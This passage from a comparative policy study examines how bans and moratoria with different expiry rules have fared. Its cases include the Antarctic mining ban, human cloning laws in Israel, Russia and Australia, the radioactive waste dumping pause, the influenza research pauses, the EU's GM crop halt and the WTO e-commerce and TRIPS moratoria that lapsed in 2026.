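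### How hard the ban has been tested

Mining in Antarctica would be extremely difficult. Ice up to three miles thick covers more than 98 per cent of the land, according to CSIS. Offshore, the sea ice shrank from about 18 million square kilometres in September 2025 to 2.6 million in February 2026, so a drilling platform could be frozen in for much of the year and would face icebergs for the rest. There are no commercial ports, airports or hospitals. A geologist estimated in 2018 that Antarctic oil would be worth extracting only above $200 a barrel, while the highest price ever reached was about $150, in 2008.

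A mining company would also have no secure right to what it found, because the treaty freezes the territorial claims and no government could give it a title that everyone recognised. The company could not stop a competitor from working the same deposit, and inspectors could examine its operations. These problems kept companies away in the 1970s, before any ban existed. Muntean thinks that the political and legal obstacles are significant but that the natural ones matter much more.

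The ban has therefore faced very little pressure. Few if any governments or companies would have mined Antarctica since 1998 even if the Protocol had allowed it, so a weak ban would probably have lasted as long as a strong one. The ban's survival is poor evidence of what would happen if someone found a rich deposit that they could afford to extract. Herzog and Parson suggest that a stricter ban, without the American exit clause, might not survive such a discovery.

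The Russian surveys are the closest thing to a test of the ban so far, and the result is not encouraging. The surveys may break the ban, yet the other parties have mostly protested or done nothing. But surveys are much cheaper than mining and easy to describe as science. An oil platform could not be presented as research, so other governments might respond to one more firmly.

The parties have found it harder to restrict activities that are already profitable. Almost 120,000 tourists visited Antarctica in 2024–25, and the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, an alliance of environmental groups, told The Straits Times that largely voluntary guidelines still govern the industry (*Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins*, 2026). In 2005 the parties adopted rules on who pays for environmental emergencies, but these have not taken effect because too few countries have ratified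 them. If mining had been as big a business in 1991 as tourism is now, Article 7 might well have failed or contained far more exceptions.

The ban may itself be one reason there is so little pressure to lift it. Companies have less reason to develop equipment for Antarctic conditions or search for deposits when they cannot lawfully use what they find. Because no industry has started, there are also no workers or shareholders to lobby for it. Banning an activity early could therefore make the ban last longer, but this case cannot show how much difference that made, because the cost of working in the ice would have discouraged the same investment.

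Hemmings and Flamm propose that the consultative parties use the present lack of pressure to go further and adopt a binding rule never to extract Antarctic oil or gas, since it is easier to give up something that has not begun than to stop it later. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition submitted a short version of their paper to the 2022 consultative meeting but did not introduce it, so the delegates never discussed it. Muntean also recommends a permanent mining ban and calls it "cost-free". A government that thinks it might want the minerals one day would disagree, as the Bush administration did in 1991. Any one of the consultative parties can block the proposal.

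## Bans on human reproductive cloning

Governments began banning human cloning before anyone could do it, just as they banned mining in Antarctica in 1991 before anyone was ready to mine there. Most cloning bans, however, are national laws, and their rules for ending differ. Israel and Russia gave their bans expiry dates and Australia required a review, so all three countries have had to decide again whether to keep them.

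### Two uses of one technique

Cloning usually means somatic-cell nuclear transfer. A scientist removes the nucleus from an egg, replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell, and uses an electric pulse or chemicals to start the egg dividing. The embryo has almost the same DNA as the person who supplied the body cell.

In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place a cloned embryo in a womb to grow into a child. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists let the embryo grow for about five days and then take stem cells from it, which destroys it. They hope to use the cells to study diseases or grow tissue that a patient's body will not reject.

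Reproductive cloning and research cloning begin with the same steps, which has caused most of the political trouble over cloning. Many people who think that embryos deserve protection object at least as strongly to research cloning, because it creates embryos in order to destroy them. They also argue that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would be hard to enforce once laboratories held cloned embryos. Supporters of the research reply that the law can forbid placing a cloned embryo in a womb, the one step that leads to a child.

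### The response to Dolly

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. She was the only lamb born from 277 eggs fused with udder cells. Ten days later President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning human beings and asked privately funded researchers not to attempt it. He gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a new panel of experts, ninety days to study the question.

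The commission had also asked Robert Cook-Deegan to study earlier research moratoria. It called reproductive cloning "morally unacceptable". Its members struggled to agree on the ethics, so they relied heavily on the danger to the child, Herzog and Parson write. They recommended a law imposing a moratorium of three to five years. Clinton proposed five years, and several scientific societies adopted voluntary five-year moratoria.

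The US Congress never passed a moratorium on human reproductive cloning. In 1998, after one scientist announced that he would clone humans before Congress could forbid it, senators proposed making it a crime to create any human embryo by nuclear transfer. Drug companies, medical organisations and researchers campaigned against the bill because it would also have stopped research cloning, and its opponents blocked it with a filibuster. The House passed similar bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate did not. Hardly anyone in Congress defended reproductive cloning, but the two sides could not agree to ban it separately from research cloning.

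The United States therefore has no federal law that specifically forbids cloning a child. It has the funding bar (which has no end date), some state laws, and a claim by the Food and Drug Administration that any attempt would need its approval.

In November 1997 the members of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, adopted a declaration on the human genome. Article 11 prohibits reproductive cloning, but UNESCO's *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning* (2008) notes that it is not legally binding. The first binding international ban was a protocol that the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, opened for signature in January 1998. It forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The protocol has been in force since 2001 and binds only the roughly two dozen states that have ratified it.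 Britain and Germany have not ratified it, though both forbid reproductive cloning in their own laws. The protocol has no end date, but a party can leave on about three months' notice.

### The failed UN treaty

France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty in 2001 to ban only reproductive cloning. Every UN member agreed that it should be banned, according to *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*, by the British fertility and genetics charity Progress Educational Trust. But the United States, Costa Rica and many others wanted the treaty to ban research cloning too, and countries that allowed the research refused. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. A year later the members agreed to negotiate a declaration instead of a treaty.

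The UN's Legal Committee approved the Declaration on Human Cloning on February 18, 2005, by 71 votes to 35 with 43 abstentions, according to the UN's *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). In March the General Assembly adopted it by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 members absent, according to UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005), so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted for it.

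The 2005 United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning asks states to outlaw all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. A government can read this as condemning all cloning or only the forms that offend human dignity. The Progress Educational Trust reports that Britain still voted against the declaration because it did not explicitly permit research cloning, and that Britain said its research would continue unchanged.

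Supporters of a total ban gave up a narrower treaty that nearly everyone would have accepted, because a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would have implied that research cloning was acceptable. As a result, no global agreement on cloning is binding or has a date for expiry or review.

### Israel's expiring ban

Some countries have banned human reproductive cloning in national law. The survey *Variations and voids* lists France, Germany and Italy among the countries that prohibit both reproductive and therapeutic cloning, while Greece prohibits only reproductive cloning and India relies on guidelines. The French parliament made reproductive cloning a "crime against the human species" in 2004, according to Times Higher Education's *France says no to human cloning* (2004). The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, cites a UNESCO finding that only Israel, Italy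 and Russia chose temporary bans.

Israel's law of January 1999 began as a moratorium in the strict sense. Its stated purpose, as quoted in GLPHR's *Middle East*, a collection of cloning laws, was to set "a prescribed period of five years" without certain genetic interventions to examine their moral, legal, social and scientific aspects. The law also covered heritable gene editing (changes to DNA that descendants would inherit), although the health minister could permit some of that work on a committee's advice.

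| Israeli law | Valid until | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| January 1999 | January 2004 | Original five-year moratorium |
| March 2004 | 2009 | Purpose becomes preventing reproductive cloning |
| October 2009 | May 2016 | Seven-year term |
| May 2016 | May 2020 | Covers any method of cloning |
| 2020 | May 29, 2024 | Four-year term |
| Bill of February 2024 | May 31, 2029, if passed | Would cover edited cells other than eggs and sperm |

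The first renewal was the most contested. The science committee of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, voted to make the ban permanent, against the wishes of the government and its expert advisers. Hayadan's *Ban on cloning for five years* (2004) reports that ministers insisted on another five-year limit because the science was changing quickly. Tamara Traubman, who covered the dispute for the newspaper Haaretz, called the interim result a draw, "not for now, but maybe in the future".

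The ministers won on the length of the ban, which remained temporary, but the 2004 amendment also changed its purpose. Legislators had first stopped cloning to gain time to think about it, and now they meant to prevent it. The later text in the State of Israel's *Prohibition of Genetic Intervention (Human Cloning and Genetic Manipulation of Reproductive Cells)* (1999) keeps the newer purpose.

By 2009 the committee had come to favor temporary bans. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anti-cloning law renewed for 7 years*, scientists had persuaded its members that a permanent law would scare researchers away from all cloning work, including work unrelated to making children. The committee extended the ban for seven years, two more than the government had requested. The Knesset passed the next renewal by 31 votes to 2, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset passes law against human cloning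 for next 4 years*.

Israel's ban lapsed even though nobody managed to defeat a renewal. It expired in January 2004, nearly three months before the Knesset renewed it, and again in 2009 because the government had not presented the bill in time. "They are asleep on the job," said the committee's chairman, Meir Sheetrit, who pointed out that nobody who tried to clone a human being during the gap could have been punished.

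The renewals also gave legislators regular chances to update the law. Herzog and Parson warn that new techniques can fall outside narrowly written cloning laws. This happened in Britain in November 2001, when a court ruled that the country's embryo law did not cover embryos made by nuclear transfer, and Parliament had to pass an emergency ban within weeks. Israel widened its definition in 2016, before anyone had tested the old one in court. The 2024 bill responds to research that might one day let scientists create a person without eggs or sperm.

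In the notes to that bill, the Israeli government argues for keeping the ban temporary because a new method suitable for treatment or research might appear within four or five years, and because a law that expires forces the Knesset to debate the matter and decide. The bill was on the agenda for assignment to a committee on March 4, 2024, according to the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 136 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2024). The ban lapsed again if the Knesset did not pass the bill by May 29.

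### Russia's gap and Australia's review

Russia adopted a five-year ban in 2002 and let it run out in June 2007. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, did not renew it until March 2010. A deputy health minister had warned that without a ban, foreign scientists might come to Russia to try to clone people, according to the Moscow Times' *Human Cloning Ban Extended [Russia]* (2010). The renewed ban has no fixed end date and lasts until parliament passes a law to regulate human cloning.

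Australia banned both reproductive and research cloning in 2002, with no expiry date, and required an independent review within three years. The reviewers, led by a retired judge, John Lockhart, reported in December 2005. They recommended keeping the ban on reproductive cloning but allowing scientists to create cloned embryos for research under licence. The government at first declined to change the law, so a senator introduced her own bill. In late 2006 it passed on a conscience vote, by 34 to 32 in the Senate and 82 to 62 in the House of Representatives. Anyone who places a cloned embryo in a womb still faces up to fifteen years in prison. State and territory governments also amended their laws; the Australian Capital Territory, for example, passed the *Human Cloning and Embryo Research Amendment Act 2008*. A second federal review in 2011 left the reproductive ban unchanged.

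The Australian review served its purpose by separating the ban on cloning for research, which many people wanted to change, from the ban on reproductive cloning, which hardly anyone did. The UN negotiators had failed to separate the two. Any change still needed a majority in parliament, and the research ban would have stayed if two fewer senators had voted to lift it.

In all three countries, legislators kept the ban on reproductive cloning when they had to decide on it. The gaps in the Israeli and Russian bans came from delay rather than from any wish to allow cloning. A sunset clause can therefore cause a ban to lapse because a government misses a deadline, even when almost everyone supports the ban.

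### Why nobody has cloned a child

No one has verified the birth of a cloned human. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced such a birth in December 2002 but never allowed independent DNA tests. A few fertility doctors made similar claims in the following years, also without proof.

Criminal penalties alone cannot explain why no cloned child is known to have been born, since Russia had no ban for almost three years and no verified birth followed there either. This is weak evidence, because cloning a child was probably beyond anyone's ability at the time, and a short gap in one country gives people little reason to build a laboratory.

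The most obvious obstacle is the danger. In 2018 scientists in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by the method used for Dolly. They had placed 79 embryos made from fetal cells in 21 surrogate mothers, and two healthy monkeys were born. When they used cells from adult monkeys, they transferred 181 embryos to 42 surrogates, and two infants were born but soon died. The second result matters more for human cloning, because copying an adult requires adult cells. In 2024 a Chinese team reported a cloned rhesus monkey that had survived more than two years, but only after the scientists had given the cloned embryo placenta-forming cells from an ordinary embryo.

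No responsible doctor would accept those odds for a woman and her child. But the odds are improving, and some early fears have faded. Critics in 1997 worried that clones would age prematurely. In 2016, British researchers examined thirteen cloned sheep aged seven to nine, including four from the same cell line as Dolly, and found them mostly healthy. Scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, so the first stage of the procedure works with human cells.

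Moral objection to human cloning is widespread and has changed little. When Gallup asked Americans in 2001 whether it was morally acceptable, 7 per cent said yes and 88 per cent called it wrong. The share who find it acceptable has risen somewhat but stayed below 20 per cent. The question does not separate people who object to cloning itself from those who object because it is dangerous, so the poll cannot show how many would change their minds if cloning became safe.

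Moral opposition to cloning was weaker in Israel than elsewhere. Hayadan (2003) reported that while other governments were drafting treaties against cloning, Israelis supported it in principle as a possible future treatment for infertility. The Knesset still kept renewing its ban, which suggests that safety concerns were enough to sustain it even though fewer people thought cloning was inherently wrong.

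There is also very little demand for reproductive cloning. Most infertile couples can use in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which combines eggs and sperm in a laboratory, with donated eggs or sperm if necessary. Cloning would mainly appeal to people who cannot produce eggs or sperm and reject donors, or who want a copy of a particular person. Research cloning has also lost some of its appeal, because since 2007 scientists have been able to turn ordinary human cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells without using eggs or embryos. No industry and few patients are pressing to lift the reproductive bans.

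People have probably refrained from cloning humans mostly because it is dangerous and few want it, while moral objection explains why legislators find the bans easy to renew. The evidence cannot cleanly separate these causes because nobody has yet had the chance to reject a safe method of human cloning.

### Gene editing and the 14-day rule

Heritable gene editing offers a contrast with cloning because many governments restricted both. *Human Germline Genome Modification and the Right to Science* (2020) explains that the same Israeli law forbids both. Chinese rules also prohibited both in fertility treatment. Yet in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. According to *The gap between the law and bioethics* (2020), a commentary by the law firm CMS, he had tried to make them resistant to HIV with a change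 that their children could inherit. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

The difference between gene editing and cloning had more to do with how easy each procedure was than with the rules. He Jiankui needed only a common laboratory tool and ordinary IVF embryos, and he could recruit couples in which the father had HIV. Cloning would have required many donated eggs and surrogate mothers for a small chance of a living child. If it had been as easy as gene editing, someone would probably have tried it by now.

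After the restraint on editing human embryos was broken, China made its rules stricter for both editing and cloning, though nobody was known to have broken the restraint on cloning. Since 2021 its criminal code has punished anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases.

Scientists have not agreed on a worldwide moratorium on heritable genome editing. In 2019 a group from seven countries called for a moratorium on all clinical uses, according to the Genetic Literacy Project, a website that generally favours biotechnology. The group suggested an initial fixed period of about five years, after which each country could decide whether to proceed. In May 2025 three organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. The five years suggested in 2019 would have ended by then, and scientists still had no accepted way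 to edit embryos safely.

The 14-day rule on embryo research shows that a restraint can come under pressure once it starts to limit what scientists can do. Britain and many other countries forbid scientists to grow a human embryo in the laboratory past fourteen days, roughly when its body begins to take shape. According to hPSCreg, a registry of stem cell lines, Israeli guidelines also cover the rule. For decades it had little practical effect, because researchers could not keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for twelve or thirteen days and stopped because of the limit. Five years later the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos past fourteen days from its list of forbidden experiments and said that committees could consider it case by case. Most national laws have kept the limit, but a Dutch advisory council proposed extending it to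 28 days in 2023.

### Whether the safety argument could expire

The American commission of 1997 relied on safety concerns because its members could not agree on deeper objections. Herzog and Parson point out that safety risks are likely to decline as the science advances. Most cloning laws set no condition for ending the ban and no date for reconsidering it, so a ban justified mainly by danger to the child could outlast its justification.

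Better success rates would not affect the French ban, because it treats reproductive cloning as a crime against the human species. In Israel, according to Siegel-Itzkovich's report on the 2009 renewal in The Jerusalem Post, Sheetrit also thought cloning people would be immoral even if it became safe, though he accepted that a later Knesset might reconsider. The government's 2024 notes are less definite about gene editing, which would be prohibited until both its safety and its morality can be examined.

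Safety would also be hard to prove. The early recombinant DNA rules partly blocked the evidence needed to judge safety, whereas the cloning bans still let scientists clone monkeys and gather some of the relevant evidence. But even excellent results in monkeys would leave some doubt about humans, which only the birth of cloned children could remove. Someone would have to attempt this before knowing it was safe, and nobody could lawfully do so where human cloning is a crime.

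Existing bans have not ossified by either of the tests used for the other cases. Most have no ending condition that could have been met, cloning is still dangerous, and polls show no majority for change. Opinion could shift if cloning became reliable, as it did with IVF, which many people opposed before the first birth in 1978 and accepted once they had seen healthy children. But bans on cloning prevent the births that might change people's minds.

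## Other moratoria with different expiry rules

Israel's cloning ban lapsed twice because its parliament missed a deadline, while the whaling moratorium has lasted forty years without a vote to renew it. But the two differ in so many other ways that they can't show how much the expiry rule matters. Several smaller moratoria help answer that question because their rules vary more. One depended on a scientific report, one was limited to sixty days, one was never officially acknowledged, and others expire or renew automatically on a set date.

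### Radioactive waste at sea

From the 1940s, countries routinely dumped radioactive waste in the ocean. The 1972 London Convention banned dumping the most dangerous waste, such as spent reactor fuel, but not low-level waste, which is bulky and expensive to treat on land. Most scientists thought dumping low-level waste carried little risk. Greenpeace began a campaign against it in 1978 and won support from Spain, the Nordic countries and several Pacific island states.

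The parties to the convention paused dumping in 1983. When the expert report of 1985 proved inconclusive, they could have let dumping resume, but they extended the pause and asked a new panel to report by 1993. The Soviet Union and Japan did not sign the resolution, and the United States and Britain stressed that it was voluntary.

The parties also asked the new panel to consider the "political, legal, economic, and social dimensions" of dumping, Herzog and Parson write, whereas the first experts had to assess only its risks. In 1985 a clear finding of safety might have been enough to restart dumping. Once the panel's task was wider, opponents could accept such a finding and still object on other grounds.

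The panel worked for six years and found no evidence of significant harm. It also made general statements about the importance of protecting the sea, so both sides could quote it. By then most governments had turned against dumping for other reasons. Britain had planned to continue despite the pause, but its seafarers' union refused to handle the waste. Japan had wanted to resume dumping in the Pacific but came to support a permanent ban, as did the United States. Russia's dumping in the Sea of Japan in October 1993 must have made that choice easier for Japan.

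The parties voted for a ban in November 1993. No party voted against it, but Russia, China, Britain, France and Belgium abstained. Russia then formally objected, so the ban did not bind Russia until it withdrew the objection in 2005. In the meantime, Japan had promised to help pay for a treatment plant in eastern Russia.

A review clause requires the parties to study the science and reconsider the ban every 25 years. The first review was due in early 2019, and the ban is still in force. Britain, France and Japan obeyed the ban but continued to argue that the sea was the best place for low-level waste.

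The 1985 and 1993 deadlines both led to real decisions, and each time the parties made the restraint stricter without a clear scientific reason. The ten-year delay gave campaigners time to change governments' minds, much as the long negotiations over Antarctic mining did.

### The influenza pauses

In January 2012, after two laboratories had made a bird flu virus more transmissible, 39 leading influenza researchers agreed to stop such work for sixty days. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and their safety measures, and for governments to review their policies.

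Sixty days gave governments little time for a review, and in March the researchers extended the pause indefinitely. Over the rest of the year, scientists and regulators held several meetings, including a two-day workshop at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in December, while the World Health Organization and several countries worked on guidelines. In January 2013 the researchers announced that they would resume work in countries that had approved rules. The pause had lasted about a year, six times as long as planned.

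As with recombinant DNA, the scientists who had stopped work decided for themselves when to start again. Outsiders trusted them less this time. Most countries, including the United States, had not yet adopted specific rules, and a risk assessment requested by NIH was unfinished. One critic wrote in *Nature* that many influenza scientists had used the pause for "an academic exercise of self-justification". A former president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, thought lifting the pause was more dangerous than keeping it.

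In October 2014, the US government paused funding for certain studies of influenza and of the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause had no fixed end date and was to last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" produced a new federal policy. Officials expected this to take about a year, but it took more than three. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent department adopted a procedure for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them.

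Herzog and Parson say that the funding pause affected only about two dozen experiments. Some researchers still complained that it held up work on seasonal flu vaccines and on the MERS outbreak. These researchers had a strong reason to press for the new policy that would end the pause, and the government that had imposed the pause could write that policy itself. No foreign government or rival agency could veto it. This probably explains why an open-ended pause ended at all, but not why it took three times as long as expected.

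In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order gave officials 120 days to rewrite the policy, and the suspension was to last at least until they had done so.

### Europe's unacknowledged halt to GM crops

Companies needed approval at European level to sell a new genetically modified (GM) crop in the European Union. In June 1999, twelve of the fifteen member states announced that they would suspend new approvals because they first wanted stricter rules on risk assessment, tracing and labelling. Twelve states were more than enough to block approvals in the Council of Ministers.

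The condition was fairly clear, but the European Union as a whole never adopted the suspension, so there was no measure to renew or repeal. The halt lasted as long as enough governments withheld their votes and the European Commission, the Union's executive, did not force a decision.

The Union adopted new rules in 2001 and 2003. In May 2003 the United States began a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and Canada and Argentina brought their own. Approvals resumed in the spring of 2004, soon after the new labelling rules took effect. The first was for a sweetcorn imported as food, which the Commission approved alone because ministers could not agree.

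The new rules probably did more than the trade dispute to end the halt, because the governments had asked for them. The WTO panel did not rule until 2006, two years after approvals had resumed, though the case may have encouraged the Commission to act sooner. The panel found that there had been a moratorium, which the Union had denied, and that it had caused undue delay.

Herzog and Parson argue that the denial made the halt less useful. Nobody had officially stopped approvals in order to study the risks, so nobody organised a study that both sides would trust. They think the halt may have worked more crudely, by exhausting both sides until they were willing to compromise.

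The halt ended only in part. Nine states still blocked the growing of GM crops on their territory when Herzog and Parson were writing, and in 2015 the European Union gave its members a formal right to do so. The trade case has lasted even longer, and the Union was still presenting status reports on it in January 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *Members consider request for panel to examine Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*.

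### The moratorium on digital customs duties

One WTO moratorium kept governments from taxing digital trade, and another kept them from bringing a certain kind of legal complaint. Neither was about stopping a technology, but they are useful for comparison because both had sunset clauses, and any extension needed the consent of every member.

In 1998, WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software and streamed films. They renewed it eleven times in 27 years, typically for two years at a time (Ambey, 2026, *India's digital trade dilemma deepens after WTO duty moratorium lapses*). The last renewal, in 2024, ran until the next ministerial conference or March 31, 2026, whichever came first (Digital Watch, *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses*).

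At that conference, in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, the United States, the European Union, Japan and others wanted to make the moratorium permanent. The US trade representative's office said afterwards that 164 of the 166 members had accepted an extension to the end of 2030, but that Brazil and Turkey had blocked it (USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026)). The office was a party to the argument, but Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) also describes a dispute over the extension's length. The chair said the conference "ran out of time".

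Brazil later said it would consider the usual two years, according to people familiar with its statement who spoke to the Third World Network, a trade and development campaign group. Almost every member, perhaps including Brazil, would have accepted some extension, but the moratorium lapsed because extending it required consensus and members could not agree whether the extension should last two years or more than four.

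The moratorium has expired, and it had arguably lapsed once before. Ministers left their 1999 conference in Seattle without renewing it and did not agree on a new pledge until they met in Doha two years later. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) nevertheless reports that it has now expired "for the first time since its introduction in 1998".

Members began arranging substitutes within days. On April 2, 2026, 23 countries promised not to charge the duties until the next meeting of the WTO's General Council, which runs the organisation between conferences. Turkey dropped its objection to the longer extension in May, but Brazil did not. The United States and 18 other members then made their own pact, which took effect on May 8 for an unspecified period and is open to others (The Nation's *WTO members agree e-commerce duty pact after moratorium lapses*). The head of the International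 Chamber of Commerce called it a sticking plaster and said nobody should mistake it for an agreement of the whole WTO.

A larger group of 67 members has a broader agreement on electronic commerce, but others have blocked its addition to the WTO's rules. India and Pakistan questioned the agreement's legal status in July, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). In October the United States, which isn't a participant, criticised the WTO's director-general for agreeing to hold the group's ratification documents (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’*, 2026). The General Council's October meeting ended without a decision on the lapsed moratorium (Law360, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

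The lapse left any member free under WTO rules to charge the duties, but in July Ambey found little sign that countries were rushing to do so. One reason is that many had also promised elsewhere not to charge them. The Centre on Knowledge Governance's *The TRIPS NVC Moratorium Lapsed. That’s the Real Story* reports that even Brazil had agreed to this, in a trade agreement that the South American bloc Mercosur signed in January 2026. The expiry therefore removed one of several overlapping restraints, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a moratorium expired with no other restraint in place.

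Frequent expiry dates also created uncertainty for companies while the moratorium was in force. Ashish Aggarwal of Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade association, told Ambey that companies never knew whether the next renewal would succeed. He saw little reason for the two-year term and thought six years would suit investment plans better.

### The moratorium on intellectual-property complaints

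In a non-violation complaint at the WTO, a government argues that another member's measure has deprived it of a benefit it could reasonably have expected, even though the measure breaks no rule. When members negotiated TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, developing countries feared such complaints against their controls on drug prices, which the agreement doesn't mention. The United States and Switzerland wanted to allow the complaints, so that members could not avoid their obligations by reading them narrowly.

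Article 64 of the TRIPS Agreement ruled out non-violation complaints for five years from January 1995, while a council of members was to work out how they should operate. Extending the period required consensus. It expired without an extension, and ministers did not promise to refrain from such complaints until they met in Doha in 2001. They renewed that promise regularly, but the council never agreed on how the complaints should work.

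The promise lapsed in Yaoundé on the same day as the moratorium on customs duties, to which it had become linked. Ambey reports that India, which had long opposed the moratorium on duties, was ready to extend it to 2030, but only if members aligned the extension with their discussions on intellectual-property complaints. Linking two renewals can help each side get what it wants, but a dispute over one may then stop both.

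Members disagree about the effect of the lapse. In *Pending the Moratorium* (2026), a policy brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, Viviana Munoz Tellez and Nirmalya Syam argue that the complaints are still unavailable. On their reading, Article 64 requires members to agree by consensus on how the complaints will work before anyone can bring one, and members have not done so. They add that most members, including the European Union, Japan and Canada, have held this view for more than two decades.

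The United States and Switzerland read the article the other way. Its first paragraph applies the WTO's general dispute rules, which include non-violation complaints, "except as otherwise specifically provided". The second paragraph makes an exception for only five years. They conclude that the general rule applies once the exception and its extensions have run out.

The wording favours the American reading, because the article provides for extending the five-year period, which would serve little purpose if the complaints remained barred after it ended. The South Centre's best reply is that members have long acted on a different understanding, which can also affect how a tribunal reads a treaty. The South Centre concedes in its brief that the political promise not to bring complaints has ended, but only a real case could settle the legal question.

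Many complaints seem unlikely, according to IELP Blog's *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* (2026). Munoz Tellez and Syam worry more that the threat of a complaint will discourage poorer countries from taking lawful measures, such as those on public health.

The lapse may also have made a settlement harder to negotiate. Participants told the Third World Network that the United States and the WTO's staff had said the subject could no longer be on the intellectual-property council's agenda. Many members appeared to prefer a settlement in the General Council, possibly in a package with the moratorium on duties.

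### The Central Arctic Ocean

The agreement on fishing in the Central Arctic Ocean also has a set term, but it renews automatically. It covers about 2.8 million square kilometres of high seas around the North Pole. Canada, China, Denmark (for Greenland and the Faroe Islands), Iceland, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Korea, the United States and the European Union signed it in October 2018, when nobody was fishing there commercially. They agreed not to let their ships do so until they had international measures to manage the stocks, and to run a joint research programme in the meantime.

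The agreement took effect on June 25, 2021, for an initial term of sixteen years. From 2037 it will continue for five years at a time unless a party formally objects, either at the last meeting before the term ends or in writing at least six months before the term ends. A single objection ends the agreement for everyone, but a party that only wants to leave can withdraw at any time with six months' notice.

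Both the Arctic agreement and the WTO moratoria allow a single member to prevent an extension, but the WTO moratoria lapse if the members do nothing. Both trade moratoria lapsed when the ministers in Yaoundé ran out of time. If the Arctic parties ran out of time in 2037, the fishing ban would continue. The Arctic agreement also fixes the length of each extension in advance, so the ban can't lapse because the parties disagree over whether to renew it for two years or four.

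Under automatic renewal, a country could still bargain by threatening to object unless the others gave it a fishing quota. But it would have to object openly and take the blame for ending the agreement. Brazil, by comparison, could present itself as willing to renew the moratorium on duties for a shorter time.

### How often a date forced a decision

Four of these restraints have reached an expiry date or a deadline for a report, and only the dumping moratorium led to decisions that changed policy.

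| Restraint | Dates reached | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dumping of low-level radioactive waste | 1985, 1993 | Indefinite extension, then a ban |
| Influenza researchers' pause | March 2012 | Indefinite extension; ended in January 2013 |
| US funding pause | None set | Ended in December 2017 with a new policy |
| European halt to GM crop approvals | None set | Ended in 2004 under new rules |
| WTO moratorium on digital duties | About every two years | Eleven renewals; lapsed in March 2026 |
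| WTO moratorium on intellectual-property complaints | Start of 2000, then about every two years from 2001 | Gap until 2001, then regular renewals; lapsed in March 2026 |
| Central Arctic fishing ban | None before 2037 | In force |

Most of the trade renewals left the underlying dispute unresolved. Not all of them were formalities, because India and other developing countries resisted the last two extensions of the moratorium on duties before giving way. The expiry in March 2026 had consequences, but it happened because members failed to reach a decision in time, not because they decided to end either moratorium.

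The US funding pause and the European halt had no end dates, but both ended once the authorities had written the rules they were waiting for. A condition that somebody has the power and a reason to meet may therefore work better than an expiry date. Two cases are too few to establish this, and a condition that depends on many governments can go unmet for decades, as with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force.

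Negotiators chose these expiry rules to fit disputes they already had, so the cases are not a controlled experiment. The WTO's members limited their moratorium on intellectual-property complaints to five years because they could not agree on anything more lasting, and the same disagreement then blocked every attempt to settle the question. A short term may therefore reflect an existing dispute as much as it affects what happens later.

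The voting rules also differed. The parties to the London Convention could adopt their ban despite five abstentions because an amendment needed only a two-thirds majority. Under the same rule at the WTO, the 164 members that reportedly supported an extension in Yaoundé would have been more than enough. The WTO moratorium lapsed because it had an expiry date and extending it required consensus, and this case can't show how much each contributed.

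The two trade moratoria are also closer to one observation than two, because the same governments negotiated them together and let them expire on the same day. The influenza pauses are the closest to a fair comparison, because they covered similar research and only one began with a set end date. Both lasted several times longer than planned. But scientists ran the first and a government ran the second, and laboratory accidents between the two had made officials more cautious. The Arctic agreement's automatic renewal will not be tested until 2037.

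## What comparative studies and counts of treaties show

Few scholars have compared moratoria. In 2016, Herzog and Parson looked for earlier work and found three studies that tried to draw general lessons. Two of these relied on two cases each, and the third had very little evidence.

For their own twelve cases, they required each moratorium to suspend a well-defined activity and to have at least some supporters who saw it as temporary or conditional. It had to have been adopted, not just proposed, since roughly the middle of the twentieth century. It also had to have caused significant debate in the United States or internationally, and other scholars had to have written enough about it. Seven of the cases are diplomatic and five are from biology.

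Seven of the twelve cases fit one of the three types cleanly. The other five are mixtures and include most of the cases that people still argue about.

| Type | Cases | Record up to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Recombinant DNA; influenza research | The scientists' pauses ended after seven months and one year |
| Bargaining | Antarctic territorial claims; US–Mexico drilling buffer; intellectual-property complaints; nuclear testing | From three years, for the first test moratorium, to 65 so far for the freeze on claims |
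| Principled conflict | Fetal research in the United States | On and off since 1974 |
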